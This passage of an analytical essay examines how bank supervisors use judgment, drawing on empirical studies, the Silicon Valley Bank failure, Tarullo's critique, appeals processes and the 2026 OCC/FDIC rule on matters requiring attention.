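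Capital requirements are also set to fall. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the whole financial system, lowered its benchmark for the system's capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. In November 2026 it proposed changes that would reduce major banks' requirements by about half a percentage point, as Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reported. The quality of supervision matters more when banks have less capital to absorb the losses from a mistake.

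Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, argued in the PRA's annual report that growth depends on confidence in the financial system, so the PRA's safety and growth aims support each other. That is plausible over decades, since the 2008 crisis caused a deep recession, but the aims can conflict in a single year. Progress on growth is also easier to demonstrate, because the PRA has no count of the bank failures its supervisors prevented. For its growth and competitiveness objective, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) publishes metrics. It can also report that decisions on senior managers' applications took an average of 28 days in the latest quarter, down from 62 a year earlier.

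## Does supervisory judgment catch trouble in time?

Bank failures are public, but nobody can count the ones that supervisors have prevented. In the United States, the supervising agency's Inspector General (its internal watchdog) must investigate any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. Outsiders learn most of what they know about supervisors' decisions from these investigations. Tarullo relies on them but warns against reading too much into them. The investigators already know that the bank failed, so a decision that was difficult but reasonable at the time can look foolish. The investigations also leave out cases where a supervisor talked a bank out of a dangerous plan, and most of the banks they cover are small, because governments have usually kept large ones afloat.

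Economists can avoid some of this bias by studying many banks, including healthy ones. But supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would make supervision look harmful. Researchers therefore look for banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### Banks that receive more attention

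Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found such a reason in the Federal Reserve's district boundaries, which date from 1913. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, and the Reserve Bank in each one supervises the bank holding companies based there. At the end of 2014, the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would be among the largest in St. Louis but far from the top in New York.

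The three economists used confidential records of how supervisors spent their time from 2006 to 2014. The top banks in each district (the five largest, plus any close in size to the fifth) received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. The economists matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower by size in other districts.

The banks with more supervision were safer. Their share of bad loans was 15–25% lower than at their matches, and their earnings were less volatile, especially in downturns. They were about as profitable as their matches, and their growth was not significantly slower. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in earnings volatility, which the economists equate with 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital.

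These estimates leave out the very largest banks, which had no match of similar size in another district. The biggest bank in a region may also be safer because it has loyal customers or less competition. Hirtle and colleagues adjusted for market share but concede that they can't fully rule this out. They also can't tell what supervisors did with the extra hours, so some of the benefit may come from checking compliance with rules.

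### What happened when the supervisors quit

A stronger test comes from a natural experiment in 1983, which Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which mainly made home loans. In September 1983, the Home Loan Bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice and offered its staff little help with relocating.

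Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover almost 500 S&Ls across 550,000 square miles. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

The study focuses on federally chartered S&Ls, which followed the same rules in every district. In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the S&Ls affected by the move raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew much faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because officials took longer to close them once they were insolvent.

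A regional property boom can't easily explain this, since similar commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, did not follow the same pattern. The timing also fits, as Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a 2017 version of their paper that the extra risk-taking stopped after the authorities brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country.

The episode is particularly useful evidence about judgment because S&L oversight separated judgment from rule-checking. Examiners employed by a board in Washington checked S&Ls' books for breaches of the rules, and had no authority to question what the assets were worth. Regional supervisors assessed the quality of the assets and the managers, and pressed S&L boards to change course. Most of the people who quit were regional supervisors. But the move also disrupted examinations, whose number did not recover until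 1986, so the separation was not perfect.

It was also an extreme case, because almost all of the supervisors left at once, soon after Congress had allowed S&Ls to make riskier property investments. The study is good evidence that banks take advantage when supervisors disappear, but it can't show how much an agency would gain by adding a tenth more staff or lose by cutting a tenth.

### Does strictness reduce lending?

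US banks typically fail because supervisors decide to close them, and that decision depends on how little equity remains in the bank's accounts. Supervisors also influence those accounts, because they can make a troubled bank recognise losses it would rather postpone. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found that banks with stricter supervisors recognised more losses during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Those supervisors were also more likely to close troubled banks, and did so faster, which saved the deposit insurance fund money. The paper also found some sign that strictness could reduce lending, and the benefit would be less impressive if banks became safer only by lending less.

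*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies banks that got stricter supervisors after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011. These banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, and the increase was concentrated among banks with plenty of capital.

The two results are compatible. A weak bank that has to recognize its losses has less capital to support new loans, while a sound bank may lend more after supervisors make it fix how it selects and manages loans. Supervisors who want to be strict without causing a credit shortage should therefore act while banks are still healthy, which requires spotting problems early.

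### What examiners know that the accounts don't show

Supervisors can act early only if they know something that is not yet obvious from a bank's accounts. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they have such knowledge, using 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. The Fed gave each company a composite rating from 1 (best) to 5, as in CAMELS. The researchers predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, where it had one, its share price. They treated the gap between the actual and predicted ratings as a measure of the information the examiner had added.

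The predictions account for 70–80% of the variation in ratings, and the average gap between predicted and actual ratings was 0.22 of a grade. The gaps were larger where examiners had better access to private information. For example, when an examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank, the gap was 0.03 of a grade smaller, or about 15% of the average. Off-site examinations also produced smaller gaps, mainly at companies without publicly traded shares, where outsiders know least. It is hard to see why being near the bank would matter if examiners were departing from the predictions at random.

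The 70–80% figure probably understates the role of judgment, because one of the model's inputs is the company's previous rating, which already includes the last examiner's opinion. A model that used only public accounts would better approximate supervision without examiners.

Some of the remaining gap reflects the examiner rather than the bank. Examiners who had rated other banks one grade more harshly than predicted tended to rate the next bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly than predicted.

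Examiners can also have private information and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. When a rating was one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets were 5.9% lower the following year and its ratio of equity to assets was 0.3 percentage points higher. This shows that banks respond to tough ratings, but not that the ratings were correct, because a bad rating restricts what a bank may do even if it is undeserved. A full grade is several times the average gap between actual and predicted ratings, so the typical effect would be much smaller.

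The results for lenient ratings are less favorable to examiners. A rating one grade better than predicted was associated with a rise in bad loans of 0.1 percentage points of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. If examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring about the bank, its loans should have turned out better than expected. Either the leniency was misplaced or it encouraged the bank to take more risk.

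CAMELS ratings are good at predicting which banks will fail within a year, so supervisors usually know that a bank is in serious trouble before it fails. But by then the bank has generally already made the loans that will cause its failure. Ratings also become outdated. In 1995 Cole and Gunther found that once a rating was more than two quarters old, a statistical model based on public accounts usually predicted the bank's survival better.

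None of these studies isolates the management rating. They suggest that examiners' overall assessments contain information, but they don't settle whether the management rating adds anything to what a bank's financial ratios already show. The FFIEC decided to narrow that rating without publishing evidence on this question.

### Examiners' standards over the cycle

Beyhaghi and colleagues also averaged the gaps between actual and predicted ratings for each year. Ratings were harshest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law and public scrutiny had increased, when they averaged 0.08 of a grade worse than predicted. They were lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. The researchers conclude that examiners relax when the economy is growing and become strict after a crisis.

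The low point doesn't quite fit that description, because examiners were most lenient, by 0.28 of a grade, during the crisis of 2007–2009 itself, when accurate ratings were most needed. The obvious explanation is that banks' accounts deteriorated faster than examiners lowered the banks' ratings. Some examiners may also have practiced forbearance, which means delaying action on a known problem, either because a downgrade would have made a weak bank weaker or because they hoped it would recover.

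Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the method, which assumes that the same accounts should get the same rating in any year. The researchers checked whether the effects of distance and off-site work were stable over time, but that does not test this assumption.

Supervisors have said that it is difficult to be strict in good times. In 2009 Timothy Long, the chief bank examiner at the OCC, said that telling people to stop lending at the height of a boom "is hard to do" (cited by Tarullo). During a boom, an examiner has to tell a profitable bank that the lending behind its profits is a problem, usually without any losses to point to.

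### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed on 10 March 2023, is one of the few large US banks whose supervision the public can examine in detail. The Inspector General investigated it, and the Federal Reserve published its own review along with many of the confidential letters its supervisors had sent the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had quadrupled in size in a few years by serving start-ups and technology companies. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the federal insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the banking industry. SVB's depositors therefore had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Because so many were in the same industry, they were also likely to need their money at the same time. When venture capital became scarce in 2022, start-ups began to spend their deposits.

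SVB had put much of this money into Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds, which made up about twice as large a share of its assets as at similar banks. According to the Fed, these securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, which means they would lose about 6% of their value if interest rates rose by one percentage point. In 2022 the Fed raised its main interest rate by 0.75 points at four meetings. SVB had dropped the hedges that would have covered some of the loss, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

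SVB's capital ratios stayed well above the minimum throughout. The bank classified most of its bonds as investments it would keep until they matured, so it did not have to subtract the losses on them from its capital unless it sold them. It reported about $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

The second figure is arguably too harsh, because higher interest rates also help a bank whose depositors accept low interest. The bank can lend their money at the higher rates while paying them little more than before, but only as long as they stay.

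### What the supervisors did

SVB's supervisors noticed problems. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate in March 2023 that they had issued six findings in late 2021 about how the bank managed liquidity risk. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered its management rating to "fair" and graded its governance and controls "deficient-1", so the bank no longer counted as well managed. In November they issued a finding about how it managed interest-rate risk. By the time it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

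The supervisors had correctly identified SVB as badly run at least seven months before it failed. But Tarullo finds no sign in the published documents that they understood how much danger it was in. They concentrated almost entirely on SVB's process for managing liquidity risk, rather than on whether it would have enough cash if depositors left. The Inspector General found that they were reassured because the bank was buying Treasury and government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default. They did not appreciate how much less cash those bonds would raise after interest rates rose.

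Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also took no action on two clear warnings. In July 2022 the bank became subject to a rule requiring it to keep enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test, and it fell short. Its managers described the shortfall as "operational" and not "real", and the supervisors may have accepted this explanation.

The other warning was worse. When SVB's models of liquidity and interest-rate risk produced unfavourable results, the bank changed the models' assumptions and carried on as before. An examiner could see the problem without advanced mathematics, but the supervisors were slow to respond. They were also generally slow to turn their concerns into formal notices or lower ratings.

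Supervisors had been allowing months for each step, but depositors brought the bank down in less than two days. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $24 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and that evening the bank told regulators it expected to lose another $100 billion in deposits the following day. Regulators closed it before those withdrawals could happen.

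Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and First Republic Bank failed several weeks later. Silicon Valley Bank had been the 16th largest bank in the country, Signature the 29th and First Republic the 14th. Tarullo argues that three large failures so close together suggest that supervision can't reliably offset serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. The argument is reasonable, but the three cases are not independent. First Republic was less exposed than the other two and might have survived if its depositors had not seen them collapse.

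### Two explanations for the failure

The current leaders of the US agencies believe supervisors have spent too much time on process and too little on financial risk. Bowman said in June 2025 that the new emphasis on material financial risk was meant to shift attention away from processes and documentation. The revised CAMELS definitions follow the same reasoning.

The SVB case supports this diagnosis. Its supervisors wrote about liquidity planning while the bank's liquidity deteriorated. They could have seen the main problem without confidential information, because bank analysts already knew about the unrecognised losses on its bonds. A competent examiner who ignored governance and spent a week on the bond portfolio might have done better than the whole team.

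Tarullo accepts that supervisors sometimes focus on a bank's procedures and neglect its finances, but he thinks the agencies' remedy is badly misguided. The financial indicators supervisors would naturally use, such as the capital ratio, made SVB look healthy. The altered model assumptions were both a fault in the bank's processes and one of the best clues to its financial condition, so it is hard to see how an examiner could classify them as either procedural or financial.

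SVB's parent lost its "well managed" status in 2022 because of a deficient-1 grade for governance and controls. Under the test the Fed adopted for large banking groups in 2025, the parent would have kept that status if its grades for capital and liquidity were adequate. In that case, the new test would have removed one of the few formal consequences the bank faced. SVB still failed under the old test, so its case doesn't prove that the new one is worse.

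Tarullo's explanation is that supervisors lacked the expertise, backing and incentives to act on their judgment. There is good evidence that they lacked expertise. The Inspector General reported that the team assigned to SVB when it was a smaller regional bank lacked the expertise to supervise the bank as it grew. The FDIC had trouble filling its Signature team and found that the staff it did have lacked relevant experience.

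Supervising banks has also become harder. Between 1999 and 2024 the combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and much more of their business now involves complicated trading. The Fed's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022, and in October 2025 the Fed announced plans to cut it by 30%.

The evidence about whether senior officials backed their examiners is weaker. Senior officials can make it harder to take formal action by demanding more proof from the examiners who propose it, and Tarullo infers from the Inspector General's report that this happened at SVB. But investigators had no transcripts of supervisors' meetings and reported little about the supervisors' internal discussions. The published record therefore doesn't show whether a junior examiner warned of trouble and lost the argument, or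 whether nobody gave a warning.

The two explanations differ partly because Bowman's is about what supervisors look at, while Tarullo's is about why they look there and what happens when they find something. Telling examiners to concentrate on financial risk could have helped at SVB, but only if they could recognise a risk that the capital ratio did not show and get approval to act on it before the bank lost money.

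### How priorities turn into a checklist

Tarullo also argues that supervisors can miss large risks even when their leaders want them to be tough. The problem starts when an agency's leaders, who can't watch examiners every day but can see trends across the industry, sensibly give them a list of risks to look for. When a new danger appears, the leaders add it to the list, and the agency sets up procedures to ensure examiners cover every item.

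An examiner assigned to a fast-growing bank might have a list for the year that includes cybersecurity, commercial property loans and plans for a cash shortage. She might then notice that most of the bank's large depositors are start-ups that depend on the same few investors, which nothing on her list covers. Investigating this would take weeks, and she would have to take that time from the items her superiors told her to examine.

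If she skips one of those items, she risks a reprimand, particularly if that item later causes trouble. If she pursues her own concern and her superiors reject it, she loses standing with them and with her colleagues, and the bank may find out and take her less seriously. But if she works through the list and the depositors later run, she can say that she did what the agency asked.

If a bank fails, an Inspector General might criticise its supervisor. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why this prospect doesn't worry them more, and they give broadly the same answer. They say that the bank probably won't fail, and that if it does, it may be years from now, whereas they would face the consequences of ignoring the agency's priorities much sooner.

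The list therefore works well for dangers that someone senior has already thought of, and badly for the rest. It can also make examiners too strict about small things. An examiner who wants to show that she has covered an item may issue a formal notice about a minor flaw, or insist that a bank copy another bank's procedure when its own works just as well. So the same team of supervisors can be both pedantic, as banks complain, and negligent, as the public complains.

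This account of how an office works is persuasive, but the direct evidence for it is largely Tarullo's conversations, which he calls "decidedly unscientific". It also fits only half of the SVB case. A checklist could explain why nobody pursued the concentration of depositors in one industry, but not why supervisors underestimated the bond losses. Interest-rate risk was a familiar problem that had its own letter in CAMELS and had helped to ruin the S&Ls forty years earlier. Lack of expertise or backing better explains why supervisors underestimated it.

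If Tarullo is right, the agencies' current reforms will not remove the problem. A shorter list would give examiners more time, which should help. But "material financial risk" is also a priority set from above, and an examiner whose worry doesn't obviously qualify would still take a chance by raising it. The Fed has also made it harder to compare banks. Since April 2026, supervisors have needed specific approval for any horizontal review, which examines one issue at several banks at once. Such a review might have shown earlier how unusual SVB's deposits were.

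The Fed has tried to solve the incentive problem at the eight US banking groups that regulators consider important to the global financial system. After the 2007–2009 crisis it set up a network of committees where the supervisors of all eight meet with economists and market specialists. A supervisor can mention a half-formed concern there without making a formal proposal that somebody might reject. Tarullo believes this arrangement is better at finding hidden risks than ordinary supervision, though he can't say how well it has worked. Some participants told him it had become rigid even before the recent cuts. Extending it to thousands of other banks would take many more experienced supervisors than the agencies have.

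## What does discretion cost in accountability and predictability?

Supervisors can be too harsh on a sound bank or too lenient with a dangerous one. A bank knows immediately when it receives an unreasonable demand, but the public learned how patient supervisors had been with Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed.

### Overreach is easier to see than laxity

Tarullo describes a "decided asymmetry" in the oversight of supervision. A bank that thinks an examiner has gone too far can complain to the agency's leaders, go to court or seek help from a sympathetic member of Congress. Nobody is as well placed to complain about a lenient examiner. The bank benefits from the leniency, and its insured depositors have little reason to care. The few academics and campaigners who do care can't tell whether the examiner tested the bank's risk models properly.

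Other regulators get more help from outsiders than bank supervisors do. If pollution inspectors stop doing their job, people who live beside a river may notice the change in the water, but a bank's flawed risk model may do no visible harm for years.

An agency's leaders have a milder version of the same problem. Banks complain to them about strict examiners, but nobody tells them about the weaknesses that examiners miss. Leaders who responded fairly to every justified complaint could still make supervision steadily more lenient, because nearly all the complaints would be about overreach. According to Tarullo, supervisors who disagreed with a priority set from above have also occasionally diluted or ignored it while reporting that they had carried it out.

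Agency leaders can also loosen supervision deliberately without much scrutiny. To lower a capital requirement, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and be ready to defend the rule in court. It can achieve some of the same effect by telling examiners to look less closely, or by requiring more proof before they take formal action. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". Banks complain that agencies use supervision to tighten requirements without a public process. That can happen too, but the affected bank will know and can object.

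Even an announced change is hard to assess from outside. The agencies said in 2025 that examiners should spend less time on banks' processes, but outsiders can't tell whether those processes include checking the models that large banks use to calculate their capital for trading losses.

### Secrecy and reviews after a failure

Like CAMELS ratings, examination reports and most of the agencies' correspondence with banks are confidential. This information belongs to the agency, so a bank generally may not publish even its own report without permission. Freedom of information law specifically exempts it from disclosure.

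Secrecy helps prevent bank runs and encourages managers to speak frankly to examiners. A frontier AI developer has no depositors who might run, so a government would need other reasons, such as security or trade secrets, to supervise it just as secretly. The rules for banks may change. In August 2026 the FDIC and the OCC were consulting on the disclosure of bank information, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

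Tarullo doubts that publishing more would help much. Supervisors often fail because they overlook a risk, which then would not appear in their files. They might also write less down if they expected outsiders to read it. The first objection is less convincing than the second, because if a bank failed from bond losses and years of reports had left them out, the omission would be useful evidence about its supervisors.

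Official reviews of failed banks are the main exception to the secrecy. These reviews suffer from hindsight bias and are selective, and Tarullo notes that an agency may want to protect or blame particular people or offices. They also don't reliably lead to improvement. After the 2007–2009 crisis, staff at the Federal Reserve Board and the New York Fed drafted critical reviews of their own supervision, but neither institution formally adopted or published its draft at the time. Tarullo found much of the same criticism in the reports on the 2023 bank failures.

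One modest reform would be a set procedure for escalating examiners' concerns, which would name the officials who must decide and give them a deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested something similar in 2024. Tarullo thinks it would help a little, since a later review could at least establish who had failed to act.

### Appeals inside the agency

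A US bank that disagrees with its rating can appeal, but usually only within the agency that issued it. Federal law requires an "independent" appeal process, but White & Case's *FDIC amends its supervisory appeals review process* explains that the reviewer need only be someone who does not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision. In the UK, a bank can challenge a formal supervisory decision before a tribunal outside the regulator.

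Few US banks appeal, and those that do seldom win. That could mean examiners are usually right, especially since senior staff check ratings before the bank receives them. But a bank also has to consider that the same agency will examine it again next year. It can report retaliation to the FDIC's ombudsman, but it would struggle to prove that an examiner asked harder questions because of an appeal.

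On 4 August 2026 the FDIC replaced the internal committee that heard final appeals with an Office of Supervisory Appeals, which has three reviewing officials and is separate from the divisions that supervise banks, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026). The OCC proposed changes to its own appeals process in February, and Davis Polk (2026) compared them with the FDIC's.

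A stronger appeals office may give banks a fairer hearing. But no bank will appeal a rating that is too generous, so the office corrects only ratings that are too harsh. If examiners expect it to overrule them more often, they may also hesitate to give low ratings they can't fully document.

### Is this kind of discretion lawful?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments before it makes a binding rule. The requirement generally doesn't cover guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Supervision is hard to classify under the Act. An examiner's letter to one bank is neither a rule nor a formal order, but the bank will usually do what the examiner asks.

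The Bank Policy Institute and other critics argue that the agencies have used guidance and examiners' letters to impose requirements that should have gone through public comment. Commenters made similar arguments about matters requiring attention (MRAs) when the two agencies consulted on the rule they issued in August 2026. One said the expansive use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private dealings with individual banks. Another argued that the power to issue an MRA comes from the statute on "unsafe or unsound" practices. If so, an MRA about a less serious weakness would be hard to justify.

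The OCC and FDIC replied in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that their authority comes from the power to examine banks and demand information from them. They pointed out that examiners were issuing matters requiring attention (MRAs) long before Congress created the modern enforcement powers. In 1951, the OCC's instructions to examiners already described the page for these matters as one of the most important in an examination report.

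Tarullo argues in a 2022 article, *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, that the statutes on supervision and traditional legal doctrine amply justify supervisory discretion, and that courts have not yet created any serious obstacle to it. In the 1991 Coushatta case, for example, the Fifth Circuit declined to second-guess the FDIC's order that a bank raise capital.

Tarullo has the better argument about supervision as a whole, because Congress has repeatedly told the agencies to examine banks and judge their soundness. The critics have a better case against some practices. If an agency sends every bank the same "suggestion" and its examiners penalise any bank that ignores it, the suggestion works like a rule issued without public comment.

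Tarullo thinks the Supreme Court could eventually require public comment on some traditional forms of guidance, but he doesn't expect such a ruling soon, because the agencies have conceded nearly everything the banks wanted.

### One bank, two examiners

Discretion also makes it harder for a bank to predict how its supervisor will treat it. State-chartered banks provide a good test because a state agency and a federal agency both supervise them, often taking turns to examine them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bank. Neither the bank nor the agencies chose whose turn it was, so a consistent gap between the ratings should reflect the examiners rather than the bank.

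Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. In an earlier version of the study, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at the state banks it helped to supervise, and the FDIC made 65% of those at its own.

Both sets of examiners applied the same CAMELS definitions. Suppose a bank's condition is on the border between a 2 and a 3, and in alternate years state examiners rate it a 2 and federal examiners rate it a 3. Its deposit insurance premiums could fall and then rise, and it could gain and then lose the right to expand without prior approval, although nothing about the bank had changed.

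Banks' own accounts also varied with the examiner. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. Federal examiners probably made them recognise losses they would otherwise have postponed. This is a problem for proposals to replace examiners' opinions with financial ratios, because the ratios depend partly on how strict the examiner is.

In their 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks failed more often in states where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. This suggests that the federal ratings were often more accurate, though a weak state economy might both cause more failures and make state supervisors reluctant to add to the strain. In the published version, they linked part of the gap between state and federal ratings to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to local economic conditions.

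State officials objected to the study. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent the economists a letter with comments (CSBS (2012)), and some state regulators questioned the data. They also complained that two of the four economists worked for Federal Reserve Banks. That affiliation is a fair reason for caution about the claim that state supervisors were too lenient. It matters less for the basic finding that the two agencies were inconsistent, because inconsistency doesn't reflect well on either.

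### The power to reject a capital plan

For most of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve could stop a large bank from raising its dividend because it disliked how the bank planned its capital, even if the bank had enough capital. This was called a qualitative objection, and it came from a 2011 rule that required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion of assets to submit a capital plan every year. Each plan covered the company's expected earnings and losses in a severe recession, and the dividends and share buybacks it wanted to make.

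The Fed reviewed each plan in two ways:

- **The numbers.** The Fed used its own models to estimate the bank's losses in an imaginary recession. It could reject the plan if the bank's capital ratios would fall below the minimum after the planned dividends and buybacks.
- **The planning.** Supervisors assessed whether the bank had identified its main risks, whether its models and assumptions were reasonable, and whether its board had questioned the results. The Fed could reject the plan if they found serious weaknesses or if the bank had left major supervisory problems unresolved.

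If the Fed rejected a bank's plan, the bank could make only the shareholder payments that the Fed specifically allowed until the bank submitted an acceptable plan. The Fed announced the rejection publicly, whereas it keeps ratings secret.

Citigroup is the best-known case. In March 2014 it passed the numerical test, but the Fed rejected its plan to raise its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 5 cents a share and buy back $6.4 billion of stock. The Fed said that Citigroup had trouble projecting revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and that the bank's own stress scenario did not reflect all its risks. Citigroup's share price fell by about 5% the next day. The Fed approved Citigroup's plan in 2015.

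The table lists the banks whose plans the Fed rejected on qualitative grounds although they passed the numerical test.

| Year | Rejected on qualitative grounds |
|---|---|
| 2013 | BB&T |
| 2014 | Citigroup, and the US arms of HSBC, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander |
| 2015 | The US arms of Deutsche Bank and Santander |
| 2016 | The US arms of Deutsche Bank and Santander |
| 2017 | None |
| 2018 | The US arm of Deutsche Bank |

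Eight of the ten rejections involved foreign-owned banks. Their US managers may have had less control over data and systems, or the Fed may have been stricter with foreign-owned banks. The Fed's short public explanations did not give outsiders enough detail to tell.

Banks complained mainly that they couldn't know what would pass. The Fed published its general expectations for capital planning but could not say how far a bank could fall short before losing its dividend increase. In 2016 the GAO also urged the Fed to disclose more about how it made these decisions. Banks responded to the uncertainty by producing huge amounts of documentation, some of which probably did more to reassure the Fed than to improve their planning.

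The reviews also missed errors. In 2014 the Fed approved Bank of America's capital plan, and a month later the bank disclosed that it had been overstating its regulatory capital by about $4 billion. It had to suspend its planned dividend increase and buybacks and submit a new plan.

The advantage of the qualitative objection was that banks took it seriously. A chief executive who might have to announce that the Fed had blocked the dividend had a strong reason to fix the bank's models that year. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, could leave dozens of supervisory findings open without immediate consequences for its shareholders.

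The Fed gave up this power in stages. In early 2017 it exempted smaller and simpler banks. That April, Tarullo, who was leaving the Fed after overseeing much of its post-crisis regulation, suggested phasing out the objection for the rest. In March 2019 the Fed dropped it for most of the remaining banks, starting with that year's review, and kept it temporarily for a few that were newer to the process. It said that most large banks had become much better at capital planning, which supervisors would continue to assess in their ordinary work.

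The decision made dividends more predictable but reduced accountability to the public. Supervisors still judge how well a bank plans its capital, but their conclusions now go into confidential letters and ratings. Banks found the old system hard to predict, but outsiders could see when the Fed had acted and ask whether it was right.

### Defining "unsafe or unsound"

The agencies have since tried to clarify what examiners may demand. In 2021 all three adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance is not legally binding. An examiner can use guidance to illustrate good practice but cannot treat a departure from it as a violation. Banks had also asked the agencies to limit MRAs to breaches of the law and unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies refused because they wanted examiners to raise weaknesses before they became that serious.

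In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed tighter standards for MRAs and for unsafe or unsound practices. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Congress had used the phrase "unsafe or unsound" for decades without defining it. Some courts relied on a description that John Horne, a senior regulator of savings and loan associations, gave Congress in 1966. The table compares his description with the new standards.

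| Standard | How probable must the harm be? | What kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Horne's description of an unsafe or unsound practice | Possible, if the practice continues | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance fund |
| Unsafe or unsound practice, 2026 rule | Likely, if the practice continues, or already done | Material harm to the bank's financial condition. A likely material risk of loss to the insurance fund also counts |
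| MRA, 2026 rule | Reasonable to expect under current or foreseeable conditions, or already done | The same, but a breach of banking law can also justify an MRA |

Unless it broke the law, a bank meets the definition only if it also departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". A bank that takes a large risk prudently does not meet the definition, even if the risk turns out very badly.

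Examiners can still raise smaller concerns as "observations", but they are not allowed to treat these like matters requiring attention (MRAs). The OCC and FDIC intend to issue MRAs for breaches of the law only when the breaches are substantive, such as those that are repeated, involve self-dealing by insiders or cause more than minimal harm to customers.

The final rule is close to the proposal, but its definition no longer covers enforcement against individual bankers, who remain subject to the older standards. The agencies made this change after commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct would rarely cause material harm to a very large bank. Under the proposal, someone could have made reckless loans there without consequence, then moved to a small bank and done it again.

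The definition is less precise than it appears. Banks asked the agencies to define "likely" as a probability of at least 51%, to set a period within which the harm must be likely to occur, and to define "material" as a percentage of capital. The agencies declined all three requests and also refused to list the generally accepted standards of prudent operation. They left these questions to examiners, who must base their decisions on "objective facts and sound reasoning".

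Suppose a weakness in a bank's computer systems creates a 10% chance each year of a loss that would wipe out a third of its capital. The loss is unlikely in any one year, but the chance that it will happen at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Without a fixed period, one examiner could reasonably call the harm likely and another could disagree. The agencies also say they will apply a lower threshold for material harm to banks with riskier or more complex businesses. This makes sense, but it gives examiners another decision to make.

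Some commenters opposed the rule for a different reason. They argued that an agency that waits until serious harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it, and that the definition excludes improbable disasters. The agencies answered that MRAs have a lower threshold, and that examiners could have issued one to Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout that year. That is probably true, but by then the bank already owned most of the bonds. It is harder to say whether an examiner could have justified an MRA in 2021, when interest rates were near zero.

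The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes. This improves accountability because outsiders can now compare the OCC's stated policy with what its inspectors find after a failure. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). As a result, the Federal Reserve's future leaders could change its standards more easily than the OCC or the FDIC could change theirs.

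### Publishing the test in advance

The Fed kept the numerical half of its capital review after 2019, and since 2020 has used the result to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. If the Fed projects that a recession would reduce a bank's capital ratio by 4 percentage points, the bank needs roughly that much capital on top of its minimum. Banks could see the broad design of the Fed's models but not enough detail to reproduce the results.

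In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make its stress test more open and less volatile, citing changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued that month to give public comment a bigger role. Bowman later complained that it had taken a lawsuit to make the Fed act. She said the test had "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful way to appeal, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

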